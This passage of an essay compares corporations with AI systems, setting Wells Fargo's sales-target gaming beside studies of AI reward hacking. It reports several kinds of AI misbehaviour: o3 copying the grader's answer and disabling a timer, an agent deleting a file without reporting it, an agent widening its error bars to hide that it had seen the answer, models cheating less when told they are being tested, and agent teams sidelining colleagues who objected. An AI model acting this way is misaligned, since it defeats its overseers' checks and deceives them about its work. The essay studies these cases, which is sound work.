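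A group agent meets the same conditions, and its views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand will grow and the company can afford it.

| | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford it? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

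If the board votes on the two reasons and then follows the logic, it will build the factory, although two of the three directors think it should not. The company has this plan because of the voting procedure, and the plan may be foolish.

This supports a good part of Hillis's view. A corporation can literally have aims that are not simply those of its members. In a later paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares corporations with AI systems directly and treats both as non-human agents. But on this definition, the robot with the cylinders has goals too, so having goals does not show that a corporation is intelligent.

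A corporation may also pursue its goals less single-mindedly than the comparison with AI suggests, as Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. An executive may turn down a profitable course because he could go to prison for it. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the risk would not receive all of the benefit.

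### How clever is a corporation?

Yudkowsky's answer depends on whether people can divide the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 would not have played much better than its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from around the world, who chose their moves together over the internet, in a single game. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an aircraft, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee.

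AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches much the same conclusion using three categories from Bostrom. Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, which arises from many minds working together, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. They lack speed superintelligence, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists would probably not have matched Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

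In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the video-maker Robert Miles simulated a team in which everyone suggests an idea and the team keeps the best. He gave the quality of one person's ideas an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. By his account, a hundred people improve the average result by only about 25 per cent, and a thousand people bring it to around 135.

These figures are too low for the assumptions he states. With a standard deviation of 20, the best of a hundred ideas should average about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. His numbers fit a standard deviation nearer ten. His point about diminishing returns still holds, because the first hundred people add about 50 points and the next nine hundred add only 15. Miles left his viewers to work out the case of seven billion people, where the best idea should average about 228.

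The model overrates corporations by assuming that someone will recognise the best idea. Miles gives the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A commentator at first took the move for a mistake, and managers would almost certainly have turned it down if an employee had suggested it. The model also underrates corporations, because real colleagues improve one another's ideas as well as choosing between them. One reader of the AISafety.info article argued that ordinary minds could emulate a greater one if they were organised cleverly enough. That may be possible in principle, but Kasparov's opponents did not manage it.

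Miles distinguishes throughput, how much work a system completes in a given time, from latency, how long it takes to deal with any one thing. A corporation can have superhuman throughput, but it can't react faster than the people whose decisions it has to wait for. He thinks this limit is a large part of why governments can control corporations at all. Stross concedes the same point by calling corporations "slow", and he expected the law to cope even worse with true AIs than it does with companies.

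Hillis's view that corporations are hybrids of people and machines offers a reply, though he did not direct it at Miles or Yudkowsky. Miles assumes, for simplicity, that corporations do not use AI, and Yudkowsky likewise treats a corporation's intelligence as almost entirely human. In his talk, Hillis described AI systems as the "artificial brains" of organisations that already have their own goals. If a company lets software make its decisions, the speed and judgement of its staff no longer limit it in the same way. But the superhuman ability then comes from the computers, and it gives no reason to call the corporations of Wiener's day, with their telephones and tabulating machines, superintelligent.

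## Do organisations and AI systems fail in the same way when asked the wrong question?

Wiener's practical claim requires only that an organisation works on the question its managers actually ask, whether or not corporations are intelligent. That question is often a target, and if the target leaves out something the managers care about, their staff may meet it in a way that defeats its purpose. When software does this, AI researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Two well-documented cases involve an American bank and an AI model.

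### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

From 1998 Wells Fargo relied increasingly on "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. In a 2012 statement of its values, the bank wrote that it started "with what the customer needs". But its branch staff had sales goals and bonuses for meeting them. The bank was asking staff how many products they could sell, whether or not customers would use them.

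Thousands of employees answered it by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's own analysis, which the regulator cited in the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016), covered May 2011 to July 2015. It found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.)

Some bonuses counted a new account only if money went into it soon after it opened, which should have ruled out empty accounts. Employees met this condition by moving money from the customer's real account into the new one for long enough to earn the credit. The stricter target led employees to meet it in a more harmful way. It also did not make the accounts much more valuable to the bank. Only about 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred any fees, which came to about $2 million.

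According to the Department of Justice's 2020 settlement announcement, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, staff called these practices "gaming". The top managers of the retail division knew about them by 2002, and knew that the sales goals were making them worse. An internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004, and another said in 2005 that it was "spiraling out of control". Some employees changed customers' contact details so that the bank could not reach them, even for a satisfaction survey, which made customers less likely to find out.

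The division's leaders kept the sales goals and told the bank's board that the problem was individual misconduct. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 people for such misconduct between January 2011 and September 2016, and the gaming continued.

Outsiders eventually stopped it. In 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* interviewed current and former employees and described the pressure on staff, and in 2015 the city's attorney sued. In September 2016 the bank settled, agreeing to penalties of $100 million to the federal consumer regulator, $35 million to the banking regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles, as the CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2016) records. Within a week the bank said it would abolish product sales goals in its branches. The division's managers had known about the gaming for fourteen years before the bank changed the question. The bank settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the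 agency's findings, but in 2020 it admitted the Justice Department's account and agreed to pay $3 billion.

### A program that did no work

The second case comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR staff asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software worked out the correct answer, compared it with the program's output, and timed the program.

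The program that o3 wrote searched the scoring software for the answer the software had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The test scored it as correct and almost infinitely fast, although the program had not done the calculation.

In another test, a model had to speed up the training of an AI system while keeping the resulting weights, the numbers a system learns, nearly the same. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that the model can exploit a loophole by copying the original's finished weights and skipping the training.

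How often o3 did this sort of thing depended heavily on the test. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks it happened in every run. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

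Unlike Wiener's Monkey's Paw machine, o3 could detect that something was wrong. When METR asked whether o3's plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR used to test this. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, although METR acknowledged that the story was contrived and o3 may not have treated it as real.

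Nothing in the test stopped o3 from cheating. METR's staff found the cheating by looking into suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When they compared the two methods on an earlier model, each missed cases that the other had found. They excluded successful cheats from the reported results, which corrected the measurement but didn't change the model.

METR warned developers against simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, since the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggested fixing the scoring function instead. Wells Fargo had relied on dismissing staff, while some employees found ways to hide the accounts from customers.

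### Has the problem gone away?

It is now much rarer in the best models. In June 2026, METR (2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In July, according to Constantin (2026), all five models in a British government test of cyber skills cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

By December, models varied very widely in how often they cheated. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which a model cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 per cent in the same test. He also describes an agent (a model that acts on its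 own over many steps) assigned to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

A model may get a low score for cheating partly because it recognises that it is being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version.

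Some agents also hide what they have done. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from an advocacy newsletter, describes an agent that accidentally saw the right answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. The Wells Fargo employees who changed customers' telephone numbers did so for a similar reason.

### Incomplete contracts

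A bank and a computer program can go wrong in similar ways because the instructions given to both are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI systems with employees and contractors. Economists and lawyers have long studied how one person can get another to act on their behalf. An ideal contract would specify what to do in every possible situation, but real contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee everything or afford to write it all down. A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, has gaps for the same reason.

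In a stock example from AI safety, a robot gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and there is a vase in the way. If the reward function leaves out the vase, the robot has no reason to go round it. A removal man would go round the vase even if his contract left it out too, because he knows that customers don't want their things broken and that he may have to pay if he breaks them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that human contracts work because laws and shared norms fill such gaps.

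The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had worked out in 1991 how such gaps should affect pay. Suppose a bank clerk divides a 40-hour week between opening accounts, which the bank can count, and looking after customers, which it can't. If the bank pays her a bonus for each account, she earns most by spending all 40 hours on accounts. On a fixed salary, she loses nothing by dividing her time as the bank would like. When the uncounted work matters enough, the bank may do best to pay no bonus at all.

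Wells Fargo did roughly this when it abolished its sales goals. A developer using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores, has no simple equivalent. This training changes the system's behaviour through the scores, so the developer has to improve them or add another kind of training.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers try to build AI that fills gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around a contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) took up the comparison and connected it with social norms. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI systems should estimate what the people affected would agree to, using shortcuts where a full answer would take too much effort. Developers have also tried writing the norms down. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a published constitution, and OpenAI has published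 a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. But these documents can't cover every situation either.

The theory explains why the targets had gaps better than it explains what happened next. Wells Fargo's staff and o3 both had the information that their targets left out. People who forge signatures know that customers haven't agreed, and o3 could report that its plan was not what the user wanted. An AI system that understands our norms perfectly may still not follow them. Human contracts depend on enforcement as well as understanding, and at Wells Fargo enforcement took more than a decade.

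### Where the comparison breaks down

An employee can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Doing so can hurt the employee, but in a large workforce somebody may do it anyway, as people did at Wells Fargo. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than employees are, and on METR's worst task o3 cheated in every run. METR knew of only one comparable case among people given the same tests, although it paid them for high scores. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

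Companies also face courts, regulators and competitors. A court can't usefully fine a model, so it has to penalise the company that built or used it. Competition may still help, because customers dislike software that only appears to work.

Gaming spread among Wells Fargo's staff over many years, but cheating can spread among AI agents during a single project. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Catching the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. These results suggest that the bank's policy of dismissing the people it caught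 would work poorly on AI agents too.

AI systems are easier to test than organisations. METR could give o3 the same task 20 times with different instructions, ask it about its plan, and check parts of its written reasoning. Nobody can rerun Wells Fargo's history from 1998 without the sales goals. This advantage will shrink if models learn to recognise tests or stop writing down their reasoning.

### When metal replaces flesh

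The comparison so far has treated organisations and AI systems as separate, but companies now use AI agents to do work their staff used to do. The organisations that Hillis describes as hybrids of people and information technology are using more technology and may need fewer people.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could weaken one of the reasons institutions serve people. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers, so both have to keep people reasonably willing to take part. If AI can do the work, an institution can treat people badly and still function. People may lose influence over politics and culture at the same time, which would make it harder to use either to correct the economy. They think this could end in catastrophe without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and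 Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to catastrophe, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations and willing investors, which a society in serious trouble might not keep supplying.

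Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Democratic states don't need their labour but spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that younger workers support pensions because they expect to receive them later, and that nobody has seen a state in which hardly anyone's work is needed. Both points seem right, but the second also means there is little direct evidence for their own prediction.

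Wells Fargo needed people to open its accounts, and some of those people objected. There is better evidence on the smaller question of whether AI agents in the same jobs would object too.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. They used 12 tasks in which a less ethical choice could bring a better business result. Ten were consultancy projects based on cases that American federal agencies had brought against companies, such as one about a bank's discriminatory lending. In these, the agents had roles such as research director or cost specialist and emailed one another. In the other two, a team of agents acting as programmers had to recommend news articles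 from a collection that included false ones, or decide which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

The researchers scored business results and ethics from 0 to 1. For the consultancy projects, another model judged ethics against a version of Claude's constitution. For the programming tasks, they directly measured the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, first with Claude Opus 4.1 and then with the newer Opus 4.5.

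| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused consultancy projects more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but about 78 per cent of the gap in ethics scores remained when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

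The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and agents given a piece such as financial projections tended not to consider ethics, while agents who could see the whole project raised concerns. Second, when some agents objected or refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Reviewers did little to help. One approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had itself written a more balanced way of recommending news.

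This provides some of the evidence missing from Wiener's remark about cogs. An organisation that gives each member a small part of the problem can pursue its goal more literally, even if every member would have behaved better alone. The evidence is only indirect for people, because they can take their objections outside the organisation when their colleagues stop answering.

The effect isn't inevitable in AI either. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three kinds of task but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team.
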